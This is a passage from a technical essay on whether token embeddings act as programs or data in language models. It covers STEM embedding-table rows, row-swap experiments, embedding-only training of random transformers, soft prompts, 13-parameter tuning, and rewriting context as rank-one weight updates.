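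The equation has a third form, $y = W_d\,\text{diag}(\text{SiLU}(W_g x))\,U[t]$, in which the context rescales the matrix, which then acts on the row. Sigaud and colleagues described this symmetry between inputs in gated networks. Reuse favours treating the row as the program, since the row for "Spain" is the same in every text while the gate outputs change. The same arithmetic also fits the description by Sadhukhan and colleagues, who use the language of memory and call the row an address that retrieves information from the down-projection.

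A row sets a strength and a sign for each gate output. It can't change what makes a gate open, which depends on $W_g$. It also can't change the direction in which each gate output pushes the result, except to reverse it, because the columns of $W_d$ fix those directions. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that in their larger model, the trained rows of different tokens point in almost unrelated directions, so the tokens don't just share a few settings. Researchers can train only the embeddings to test how much of an algorithm such settings can supply.

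### Why STEM keeps the gate

To decide where a table should go, Sadhukhan and colleagues trained several models of about 350 million parameters, before counting the tables, on 100 billion tokens each. One third of the feed-forward blocks in each altered model had the new design. They then measured accuracy on eight sets of common-sense questions:

| Version | Altered feed-forward blocks | Stored parameters (billions) | Average accuracy (%) |
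|---|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline | None | 0.37 | 49.72 |
| Row replaces up-projection (STEM) | $W_d(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot U[t])$ | 1.14 | 50.90 |
| Row replaces gate | $W_d(\text{SiLU}(U[t]) \odot W_u x)$ | 1.14 | 49.10 |
| Row added to up-projection | $W_d(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot (W_u x + U[t]))$ | 1.21 | 50.60 |

Replacing the up-projection with an embedding-table row chosen by the token helped, but replacing the gate with one hurt, although both versions store the same number of parameters. The proposed explanation is that the gate has to depend on context because it selects what is relevant in the current text, which a row that depends only on the token can't do.

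With the row in the gate, the block computes $W_d\,\text{diag}(\text{SiLU}(U[t]))\,W_u x$, which for any given token is a single matrix applied to $x$. The block therefore loses its nonlinear response to context, which was the reason for having two layers of weights. The row controls the block more completely than it does in STEM, since it alone determines the matrix, yet the model performs worse. A row seems to be useful only if the rest of the block can still respond nonlinearly to context.

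The differences are small, though. The gate version beat STEM on three of the eight question sets (ARC-Challenge, Social IQa and OpenBookQA). Sadhukhan and colleagues report one figure for each set, with no repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. A gap of 1.8 points between two small models is reasonable support for an explanation that the equations already make plausible, but would be weak evidence on its own. STEM also stores three times as many parameters as the baseline, which makes the comparison between them less even.

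Two further results support this. Raising the share of blocks with tables from a third to a half increased the average to 54.20, although putting tables in every block except the first brought it back down to 53.43. A separate project, *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), used the same formula and found it the most efficient way to feed embedding information into a model.

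### Swapping rows while the text stays the same

With STEM's tables, an experimenter can give a token another token's rows in every STEM layer while keeping the text, the ordinary embedding and all the other weights the same. Any change in the output must then come from the swapped rows.

Sadhukhan and colleagues gave the model the text "The capital of Spain is" and replaced Spain's rows with Germany's. The most probable next word changed from Madrid to Berlin, and the top four probabilities closely matched those for a text that actually said "Germany". When asked for a paragraph about Spain's capital, the altered model wrote about Berlin. The ordinary embedding for "Spain" was still in the residual stream, but it evidently had too little influence to prevent this.

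When two names have different numbers of tokens, the replacement rows must be adjusted to fit. To replace the rows for "United States of America", Sadhukhan and colleagues padded or repeated those for "Czech Republic" to fill the positions, and the model wrote about Prague. With a selection of the rows for the United Kingdom it wrote about London, and with those for California it wrote about Sacramento. They report that using the average of the new name's rows at every position also worked surprisingly well. The equation partly explains this. If the gate outputs stay fixed, a block's output is proportional to its row, so an average row produces the average of the separate outputs. This holds exactly for only one layer, because a changed output alters the gates in later layers.

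These examples show that swapping rows can redirect an answer, but not how often it does. Sadhukhan and colleagues write that the edits work "with high reliability and low collateral change", but they give no success rate, number of attempts or measurement of what else changed.

The Spain swap also may not show a row acting as a program. The model seems to perform the same operation, naming a capital, on a different country, which makes the row look like the operation's input. Swapping a word that names the operation would be a better test.

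Sadhukhan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *STAPLE*, did this with the word "maximum". STAPLE is a version of STEM for models that have already been trained. It keeps the up-projection and adds the row to it, as in the last line of the table above, and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$y = W_d\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big) + W_d\,\text{diag}(U[t])\,\text{SiLU}(W_g x).$$

This is the original block plus a STEM block that shares its gate. Keeping the original block made a large difference in OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. After further training, the model averaged 45.59 on ten benchmarks with added rows and 39.94 with rows that replaced the up-projection, compared with 44.39 without tables. In the small STEM models, which learned their tables and core together from the start, adding the row was no better than replacing the up-projection with it.

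The experimenters asked the STAPLE model for the largest of five numbers after replacing the embedding-table rows for "maximum" with those for "minimum". With no worked examples in the prompt, the model gave the smallest number a probability of 0.93. In a second test, the task was to write Python code to find the largest item in a list. The unaltered model almost never compares items with "<", which would make the code find the smallest item. Replacing the rows raised the probability of "<" to 0.40. Changing the word in the instruction itself had a larger effect, making "<" the most likely choice.

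In the task with five numbers, the numbers are the input and the row determines what the model does with them. The effect of the swap depends on the list. It changes the answer from 9 to 1 for the list 3, 8, 5, 1 and 9, but it doesn't change the answer when all five numbers are equal. By any reasonable reading of the test, the row therefore acts as a program in a working language model.

But with four correct worked examples in the prompt, the model gave the largest number a probability of 0.97 despite the swap, and in the code task the probability of "<" fell to 0.11. Sadhukhan and colleagues say this is consistent with the context-dependent gate reducing the row's contribution. They may be right, but the examples could also have worked through attention or through later layers that have no tables, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

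They also tested a number, using a maths problem about a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The total is 366. When they replaced the rows for "60" with those for "120" and left the question's text unchanged, the model wrote that the first month had 120 downloads, carried this through every step and reached 732, exactly as it did when the question itself said 120. The total is always 6.1 times the first month's figure, so here the row supplies a quantity and the procedure stays the same. The replacement also applied whenever the model itself wrote "60". They caution that one example doesn't show that edits are reliable in general.

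Together, the two swaps provide evidence, though thin, that a trained language model can store values with different roles in the same place. The argument for blurring had lacked this kind of evidence. The rows for "maximum" and "60" are in the same tables, and the model fetches and multiplies them in the same way, but the "maximum" row selects an operation and the "60" row mostly supplies an operand.

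Removing tables altogether is a rougher way to study what they do. When Sadhukhan and colleagues deleted all twelve from the STAPLE model without retraining it, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 40% to 9%, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 51% to 44%. If the tables held only facts, one would expect MMLU accuracy to fall more. But the rest of the model had adapted to having the tables, so removing them may have disrupted abilities that were never stored in them. The two drops also can't be compared directly, because blind guessing scores 25% on MMLU and almost nothing on GSM8K.

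### Earlier and related designs

Multiplying signals by a vector predates STEM. Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) in 2017. For each feature $f_k$ in a network, FiLM computes $\gamma_k f_k + \beta_k$, where a second input determines $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$. In their experiments, the features came from an image and the second input was a question about it, so the question changed how the network processed the image.

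In JTok, Yang and colleagues look up the multipliers in a table instead of computing them. Each token has a row in each layer, and after some rescaling the row multiplies the finished output of the feed-forward block. STEM's row multiplies the gate outputs earlier, before $W_d$ combines them. In the example with $W_d = (1, -1)$, a JTok row could double the difference between 3 and 2 or reverse its sign, but unlike a STEM row, it couldn't turn the subtraction into an addition. A second version, JTok-M, gives each token several rows, picks a few of them according to the context and adds their mixture to the stream.

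Other designs use the token to choose entire networks. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides a feed-forward block into several networks, called experts, and usually trains a small router to pick a few of them for each token. In 2021 Stephen Roller and colleagues replaced the router with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each token number to an expert. A later design, mixture of word experts, had tens or hundreds of thousands of small experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that also uses a hash function to choose experts in its first several layers.

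These designs make it hard to insist that whatever a token fetches must be data. An expert consists of weight matrices, and hardly anyone would call those data just because a token number selected them. STEM is the case where every token has its own expert and the experts share $W_g$ and $W_d$, differing only in one row, $U[t]$. Calling $U[t]$ a table entry or an expert with very few private weights is only a difference in notation. Sadhukhan and colleagues included hashed experts with a similar number of stored parameters in their small-scale comparison, and these scored 50.58 on average, practically the same as STEM's 50.90.

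The design closest to STEM in released products is the *per-layer embedding*, which Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* lists among the features of a model for phones and laptops. Sebastian Raschka explains how it works in the later Gemma 4 models:

1. The token's number selects a vector for each layer from a large table.
2. The model also converts the token's ordinary embedding into vectors of the same size and adds the two.
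3. In each layer, attention and the feed-forward block run as usual, and the resulting running vector gates that layer's token vector.
4. The model projects the gated vector back to full size, normalises it and adds it to the stream.

Gemma 3n multiplies token vectors by context in an extra step after the ordinary feed-forward block, instead of replacing part of the block as STEM does. Its token vectors are also much smaller. In one Gemma 3n model they have 256 numbers per layer, whereas a STEM row in that model would need 16,384.

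Even with such short vectors, the tables can hold more parameters than the rest of the network. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 2.34 billion parameters in per-layer embeddings for the smallest model, E2B, and 1.87 billion in the weight matrices of its language core. The next model up, E4B, has 2.82 billion in its tables, and the three larger models don't use them. Google markets E2B as having 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, which excludes the per-layer tables. Someone who took that figure as the size of the learned program would miss about half of what the model stores. Raschka points out that no one outside Google can yet tell how much the tables contribute, because there is no comparison with ordinary models of 2.3 and 5.1 billion parameters.

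Bigger models are also starting to use large lookup tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters in Engram tables, which look up short phrases instead of single tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports 51 billion in phrase tables kept off the main processor.

Google has also tried per-layer embeddings without the extra table. The model in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which converts text and other media into vectors, uses a learned matrix to compute each layer's token vector from the ordinary input embedding. A single row of the main table therefore reaches every layer directly, and its effect in each layer depends on a matrix in the core. An experimenter could not swap a token's per-layer vectors by exchanging rows in a separate table, because part of what the STEM tables would have stored is in the shared weights.

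## How much of an algorithm an embedding can supply

When Sadhukhan and colleagues gave "maximum" the embedding rows for "minimum", their model returned the smallest of five numbers. Presumably it could already do that when a prompt asked for the minimum, so the new rows only had to *select* one of two procedures that the rest of the model could carry out. The claim that an embedding can *supply* an algorithm is much stronger, because the rest of the model would then be running a procedure it previously lacked.

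In the machines described earlier, the stored number in the OR/AND network selects one of four functions, while the tape of Turing's universal machine supplies the whole algorithm.

Selecting an algorithm and supplying one are two ends of a scale, which measures how much information the embedding has to carry, given the core. Choosing among four functions takes two bits, however complicated the functions are. If the core gives no help with an algorithm, the embedding needs enough bits to describe all of it. Most real cases fall somewhere between. Asking whether the core "already" has the algorithm is less useful, because one could say that the universal machine already has every program, since for each program some tape makes the machine run it.

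Experiments can help place a case on this scale. An experimenter can replace the trained core with a random one and train the embedding again. If the algorithm disappears, the trained core must have contributed to it. The experimenter can also train the embedding on an arbitrary task, such as reproducing a random table of answers drawn up after the core was frozen. The core can't contain that table, so any success beyond chance must come from the embedding. Counting bits also helps, because an embedding too small to describe an algorithm can only have selected it.

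*Probing via Prompting* (2022) includes a comparison of the first kind. It trained a *prefix*, a set of vectors that the model reads along with its input, to extract linguistic information from GPT-2, an early language model. On the pretrained model, the prefix did better than the other methods tested. On a GPT-2 with random weights, it did worst, barely better than always giving the most common answer. The prefix was evidently using something that pretraining had put into the model, as selection predicts. But random cores can do far more when training can also change the embeddings of the input tokens.

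### Programs stored as vectors

Researchers built networks that keep their programs in a table of vectors well before current language models. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, used a small core that runs whichever program the table gives it. The core is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running state forward. Each step goes as follows:

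1. An encoder converts the current situation into a vector. In the addition task, this is the set of digits under four pointers on a scratch pad.
2. The core combines that vector with the embedding of the current program and with its own running state.
3. The core produces a probability of stopping, a search key and some arguments for the next program.
4. The network compares the search key with a key stored beside each program and calls the best match. When that program ends, control returns to the one that called it.

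A single core learned 21 programs this way, for adding numbers, sorting lists and turning pictures of cars to a standard view. It got 97% of the additions, all of the sorts and about 90% of the cars right, which was close to the accuracy of separate networks trained on one task each.

Reed and de Freitas then froze the core and added a program called MAX, which finds the largest number in a list. MAX calls the existing BUBBLESORT program and then a new one, RJMP, which moves the pointers to the right-hand end of the sorted list, where the largest number is. They trained only the vectors for MAX and RJMP. The network learned MAX perfectly, and its accuracy on the older tasks did not change.

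The new vectors partly selected from what the network already had and partly supplied something new. The core could already call one program after another, and the table already held a sorting program. The vectors added the order of the steps (sort, move right, stop), which no part of the network had held before. The training data gave this order explicitly, as records of which program to call at each step, so the experiment tested whether a vector could store a procedure, not whether the network could invent one.

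One simple program doesn't show how much of an algorithm an embedding can supply. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, objected that nobody had defined which programs a fixed core could run, or shown that a core able to run all of them exists. In their own design, the core has to run only four templates, which cover running actions in sequence, choosing between two actions and two forms of repetition. Every other program fills in the blanks of a template. One pass of bubble sort, for instance, is the template "repeat until done" with "compare and swap" as the action and "move right" as the step to the next position.

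The embedding of such a program is five keys joined end to end, which name the template, the condition to check and the programs that go in the blanks. A fixed parser reads the keys. The embedding literally supplies a line of code, and lines that refer to other lines can build up programs of any complexity. Xiao and colleagues designed the language and the parser themselves, so their network shows that vectors can hold programs for a core built to read them, but not whether ordinary training would produce such a core.

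Another option is to store the weights themselves. Le and Venkatesh (2020), in *Neurocoder*, kept pieces of weight matrices in a memory, from which a controller picks and blends the pieces that suit the current input. It then builds a matrix

$$P = \sum_n \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^{\top},$$

where $u_n$ and $v_n$ are retrieved vectors and $\sigma_n$ is a retrieved strength. The matrix, sometimes combined with an ordinary learned one, becomes the weights of a layer. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but each piece takes only 2,001 numbers. Since the memory supplies the layer, there is hardly any question of whether that layer had the algorithm beforehand. An embedding in a transformer has a harder job, because it has to work through weights that it can't replace.

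### Training only the embeddings of a random network

The most thorough test of a random core is Zhong and Andreas's *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024). They froze the attention layers and feed-forward blocks of small transformers at random weights, and trained only the token embeddings, positional embeddings and unembedding matrix.

The experiments used four tasks. *Modular addition* asks for the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 199. In *needle in a haystack*, the input is a list of up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and the network must give the value that followed a particular marker. The other two tasks were to add two ten-digit numbers and to decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. All the networks had two layers. The table gives the median accuracy, in percent, over ten random starts. Width is the length of the running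 vector.

| Task | Embeddings only, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings only, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Balanced parentheses | 100.0 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

The wide random networks solved every task, but the narrow ones did much worse, which suggests that a random core needs a lot of spare capacity. Zhong and Andreas attribute the trained network's 92.3% to imperfect training settings, so it isn't evidence that random weights are better.

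The input embeddings and the unembedding both mattered, but the input embeddings mattered more. When only the input embeddings were trainable, the networks scored 100% on three of the tasks, so for those tasks input embeddings alone were enough to get a correct algorithm out of random layers. On new modular additions, accuracy was only 1.2%. When only the unembedding was trainable, the networks did not reach near-perfect accuracy on any task.

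Their explanation is that training finds a *subspace*, a small set of directions within the 1,024-dimensional running vector, on which the random layers happen to compute the right thing, and that the embeddings keep the network's activity mostly within those directions. In the modular addition network, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation in activity after the first layer, compared with 21% in the fully trained network. The ten most variable neurons accounted for just 3%, so the computation wasn't confined to a few neurons.

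That measurement supports the explanation only in part, because in the haystack task the fully trained network was the more concentrated of the two. To test the explanation more directly, Zhong and Andreas built small random transformers of various widths as targets and trained the embeddings of a much wider random transformer to imitate their outputs. The error rose sharply as the target width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, as one would expect if training embeddings can only produce computations that fit into a few dimensions.

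In another task, the network had to memorise a random number from 0 to 511 for each of 262,144 pairs of inputs. A fully trained transformer of width 128 recalled 80.5% of the answers, while one with only its embeddings trained recalled 4.5%. Random guessing would get 0.2%, so the embeddings supplied a little information that the untrained core could not have had. They stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.88 in the fully trained network.

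On simple children's stories, the embedding-only networks wrote text that was mostly grammatical but made little sense. The best of them, with about 10 million trained numbers, predicted the next word roughly as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training. A suitable encoding of the inputs does bring these abilities out, but the conclusion makes the result sound more like pure selection than it is. In the parentheses task, the core had 25 million random, untrained numbers, and everything the network learned about the task was in about 90,000 trained ones. The random layers provided operations such as comparing and copying, and the embeddings arranged them into a method. However, those 90,000 numbers made up whole tables, mostly of position vectors, while a single token's row had only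 1,024.

### A prompt that contains the function

A *soft prompt* is a sequence of learned vectors placed before the input. The vectors don't have to match real words. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a soft prompt can make a transformer with random weights approximate any function in a very large class.

Their transformer is extremely simple, with one attention head, no feed-forward block, and random weights throughout, including the embedding and the output. Its input $x$ is a single point with a few coordinates. The proof shows how to construct the prompt, with no training involved:

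1. Choose $n$ sample points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and record the function's value $y_i$ at each of them.
2. Find a prompt vector $p_i$ for each sample such that the head's score for $p_i$ is $x \cdot x_i / h^2 - |x_i|^2 / 2h^2$, where $h$ sets how far the influence of a sample reaches, and such that the value the head copies from $p_i$ comes out as $y_i$.
3. Add the same large constant to all these scores, so that the head almost ignores the input's attention to itself.

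The second step amounts to a few linear equations for each vector, two more than $x$ has coordinates. If the running vector is at least that long, random weights allow a solution with probability one. Since softmax ignores anything that is the same in every score, the scores in step 2 have the same effect as $-|x - x_i|^2/2h^2$. The output is then very nearly

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i\, y_i}{\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x - x_i|^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

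an average of the stored values in which nearby samples count most. Statisticians have used this estimator since the 1960s.

For example, suppose the prompt stores the value 10 at the point 0 and the value 20 at the point 1, with $h = 0.5$. At the point 0.25, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the transformer outputs about 12.7.

The theorem assumes that the inputs lie on a bounded, smooth surface of dimension $d$ and that the function doesn't change too abruptly. In the best case it covers, where the output changes at most in proportion to the change in the input, the average squared error shrinks like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many prompt vectors on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many on a ten-dimensional one.

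By either of the first two tests, this counts as supply, because almost any random core will do and someone can choose the function after the core is fixed. But the prompt supplies a list of sample values with some smoothing between them. Like the lookup table discussed earlier, it contains no method for computing those values. Reed and de Freitas trained their sorting program on lists of up to 20 numbers, and it then sorted lists of up to 60. A prompt like Hsu and Lai's would need new samples for every list length, and the number of samples would grow very quickly with length.

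A suitable prompt may also be hard to find by training. In experiments on the surface of a sphere, the constructed prompts worked as well as the statistical formula. But when Hsu and Lai instead trained a prompt for the fully random transformer by gradient descent, the training produced nothing useful, almost certainly because the random weights made the attention scores too large for the optimiser.

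### What a prefix leaves unchanged

A transformer usually has to relate several tokens to each other, and there a prefix has a limit that follows from the softmax formula. Suppose an attention head gives two input tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and someone adds a prefix vector that takes half of the attention. The tokens' weights fall to 0.4 and 0.1, still in a ratio of four to one. In general, if the head's output was $r$ without the prefix, its new output is

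$$(1 - \lambda)\, r + \lambda\, v_0,$$

where $v_0$ is the prefix's value vector and $\lambda$ is the share of attention it takes. In that layer, no prefix can make the head read mostly from the second token instead of the first. It can only drown out the old result and add something of its own. Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi drew attention to this limit in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023).

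This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Hsu and Lai's input is a single token, so there are no relative weights among input tokens to change. With many prompt vectors, the added part becomes a mixture that varies with the input, and the mixture alone can approximate a complicated function. The limit is also weaker in deeper networks, because whatever the prefix adds in the first layer changes the running vectors, and with them the queries and keys in the second. The limit doesn't apply to an ordinary row of the embedding table even in the first layer, because the row is also used to compute the query at its own position.

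Experiments with trained models also show that it matters where the vectors enter. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained prefixes for every layer of a language model and compared them with vectors placed only at the input. The input-only version did significantly worse. They rank trained vectors in every layer as the most expressive way to steer a model, followed by trained vectors at the input and then ordinary words. Longer prefixes helped only up to 200 vectors for summarising text and ten for describing a table of data.

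*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument for a limit. It treats a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a range of possible tasks and narrows it down as it reads. A prompt then serves as evidence about which task the network faces, but for some target tasks no prompt is enough and the weights have to change.

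Suppose a predictor has trained on coins of every possible bias. After eight heads in ten flips, it will put the chance of heads at about 80%. But no sequence of flips will make it predict as if the coin must be either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, because more flips only narrow its estimate around a single value. Seen this way, prompting selects among the tasks that pretraining covered and can't produce a combination that training made impossible. The argument applies most directly to prompts made of real tokens. A soft prompt need not correspond to any such sequence, so it may have effects that no sequence of flips would have.

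### Counting the information

Whatever the architecture, the number of bits in a stored vector limits how many functions it can select. An embedding of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each holds at most 32,768 bits, or 4,096 bytes. It therefore has at most $2^{32{,}768}$ different settings, and with one fixed core it can't select more functions than that. The truth table of a function with 15 binary inputs and one binary output also takes 32,768 bits, one for each combination of inputs. With 16 inputs the table is twice as long, so the embedding can't select most of those functions.

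Four kilobytes is still a lot of room for an algorithm. A bubble sort written in Python takes about 100 bytes, but only because it relies on the Python interpreter, a far larger program. Likewise, the count limits what the embedding itself specifies but does not limit how complex the resulting behaviour can be, since even a single bit can choose between two enormous programs.

Real networks probably use much less of the space. At the 0.41 bits per number that Zhong and Andreas measured for embedding-only training, 2,048 numbers would store about 105 bytes of arbitrary facts. This is only a rough estimate, because the 0.41 figure comes from one small network and one task.

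*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of count to limit how many different texts a model can produce. If a model can distinguish $k$ values of each number in a vector, then $m$ prompt vectors of length $d$ can produce at most $k^{dm}$ different outputs, provided the model always picks its most probable next token. The value of $k$ is $1 + 2r/\varepsilon$, where $r$ bounds the size of the embeddings and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference the model can distinguish. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so beyond a certain length the model can produce almost none of them. Specifying an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 256,000 takes about 18 bits, so the 4,096-byte vector can specify at most about 1,800 such tokens.

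To see how close real models come to the upper limit, Meyer and colleagues froze several language models and trained one to five prompt vectors to make each model reproduce a given text exactly. The vectors nearly always succeeded up to a certain text length, beyond which the success rate fell steeply. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Across seven models, the simplest upper limit was 8 to 20 times the length the vectors achieved on passages from books. More careful estimates of the space that embeddings occupy, and of how unevenly tokens share it, lowered the limit to 5 to 11 times that length.

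The same number of vectors could reproduce longer passages from books than strings of random tokens. The core can predict little of a random string, so the prompt has to supply nearly all of it. A book is partly predictable, so the core can fill in much of the text and the prompt only has to settle what the core would otherwise get wrong. The difference in length roughly measures the core's contribution. An algorithm would presumably also take far fewer vectors to specify if the core had already learned most of its steps.

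### Thirteen trained numbers

A small change to a model can have a large effect. In an extreme example, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as the text "Think step by step, slowly".

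The 13 numbers are not an embedding. They control a *low-rank update*, a change to a weight matrix that a few vectors can describe. For each matrix $W$ that they alter,

$$W' = W + U \Sigma \Big( \sum_i v_i P_i \Big) V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the two directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices $P_i$ are small, random and fixed. Only the numbers $v_i$ are trainable, and many matrices throughout the model share them. Training used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem and a reward for correct final answers determines how the $v_i$ change.

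The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its accuracy before training was 76% according to the paper's text but 88.2% according to the table for a second experiment, so the gain could be 15 points or only about 3. The harder tests in that second experiment are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 64.6% to 74.6%, and raised the average over GSM8K and five harder sets from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised that average to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training.

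This strongly favours selection, because twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving competition problems unless the rest of the model has nearly all of it. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already had the knowledge and training only had to change its style, perhaps towards longer solutions. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit, which makes sense if larger models have more to select from.

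Reinforcement learning seems to matter as well. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead of rewards gave an accuracy of only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that learns by imitation has to absorb every detail of the examples, most of which don't help it solve problems, whereas a reward only carries information about what worked.

The result also depends on which core receives the update. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Meta's Llama models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five numbers Llama barely improved. One possible reason is that Qwen had seen similar problems during pretraining. If so, some of the apparent reasoning gain could be better access to familiar material. The update would still be selecting something already in the core, but something less general than a method for solving new problems.

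## How context, activations and weight changes can replace one another

Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematical ability by editing its weights, but most people change a model's behaviour through its prompt. A few worked examples are often enough. This is called *in-context learning* because the model picks up the task from its input while its parameters stay fixed. Adding a vector to the activations can sometimes have the same effect. In some cases, a formula can convert one kind of change into another, which makes it even harder to distinguish program from data by location.

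### A prompt rewritten as a weight change

Consider one token, the query, as it passes through an attention layer and then a feed-forward block. Suppose the attention layer outputs a vector $a$ when the query stands alone and $a + d$ when the context comes before it, so that $d$ is everything the context contributes. The first matrix of the feed-forward block, $W$, then produces $W(a+d)$. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, pointed out that a slightly different matrix would produce the same numbers without the context:

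$$W(a + d) = (W + D)\,a, \qquad D = \frac{(W d)\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}.$$

Since $a^{\top}a = |a|^2$, multiplying $D$ by $a$ gives the missing term, $Wd$. $D$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

For example, let $a = (1, 0)$, $d = (0, 1)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the context, the block computes $W(1,1) = (5, 1)$. To do without it, we need $Wd = (3, 1)$, which gives

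$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + D = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $(W + D)\,a$ is again $(5, 1)$.

Other matrices would also work. Replacing the zeros in $D$ with 3 and 1 doesn't change the result for this query, because the second number in $a$ is zero. Dherin and colleagues choose the $D$ whose squared entries have the smallest sum (10 here, against 20 for the alternative). This $D$ also leaves the block's response unchanged for any vector at right angles to $a$. The formula fails only if $a$ is zero.

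### Skip connections and real models

In a transformer, the residual stream carries the attention layer's output around the feed-forward block as well as into it. Changing $W$ corrects the computation inside the block, but the stream that goes around it still lacks $d$. Adding $d$ to the bias at the end of the block restores it. The full patch is therefore a rank-one matrix and a vector. The vector is the same kind of object as a *steering vector*, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

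Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, noticed that the original version of this correction did not quite match a standard transformer, because it left the token's own running vector out of the block's input. They replaced $a$ and $a+d$ with the block's complete input without the context, $f$, and with it, $g$. The change to the matrix becomes

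$$\Delta W = \frac{W(g - f)\,f^{\top}}{|f|^2},$$

where $f$ and $g$ already include the rescaling that precedes the block. This version holds at every position and in every layer, whereas the earlier analysis covered the last token and the first block.

Many current models have no biases to adjust. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found other ways to supply the missing vector. In Llama and Falcon models, a second rank-one change to the block's output matrix can supply it. Gemma models multiply the block's output by a learned list of scales, and changing those scales has the same effect. The method extends to a whole model one layer at a time, because each patched block that gives the right output also gives the next block the right input.

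The experiments confirm the algebra. Dherin and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on *in-context linear regression*. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of a linear function the model has not seen before, and the model must predict the output for a new input. The blocks' outputs with and without the patch differed by only about a millionth. Innocenti and Achour got a similarly close match with a five-layer model.

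Goldwaser and colleagues tested the method on language by asking Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. For each token of the forecast, they computed new weights that absorbed the prompt and everything written so far, then ran the patched model without that context. With 32-bit numbers, it produced the same token as the original model every time. In a less precise 16-bit format, the two models agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable form of the update raised agreement to 100%. The method also worked with an image in the prompt. Because the theorem guarantees a match, these tests could reveal only coding mistakes or excessive rounding error.

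### What the identity proves

The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. It also holds if another layer that mixes in context, such as a recurrent network, replaces attention. Because the identity is equally true of an untrained network reading gibberish, it can't by itself explain how a trained network learns from examples.

Nor is $D$ one stored program. It depends on the query, through both $a$ and $d$. Suppose another query has $a = (0, 1)$ and the same context contributes $d = (1, 0)$. The correct result is again $W(1, 1) = (5, 1)$. But the $D$ computed earlier has zeros in its second column, so it does nothing here, and the block returns $(3, 1)$ as if there were no context at all. This query needs its own patch,

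$$D' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

By the working definition used so far, neither patch has any reuse, although the prompt does.

Adding the two patches gives one matrix that works for both queries. However, for a query with $a = (1, 1)$ the combined matrix gives $(10, 2)$, which is correct exactly when the context contributes $(1, 1)$, the sum of its two earlier contributions. In general, one fixed change to $W$ can replace the context for every query only if $Wd$ is a linear function of $a$, and there is no reason to expect that with softmax attention.

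The location of the change is arbitrary too. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates would give the same output, and that in theory changing the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. They spread the change over all the layers to keep each update small and the arithmetic stable. The patches therefore don't show where a model stores information from a prompt.

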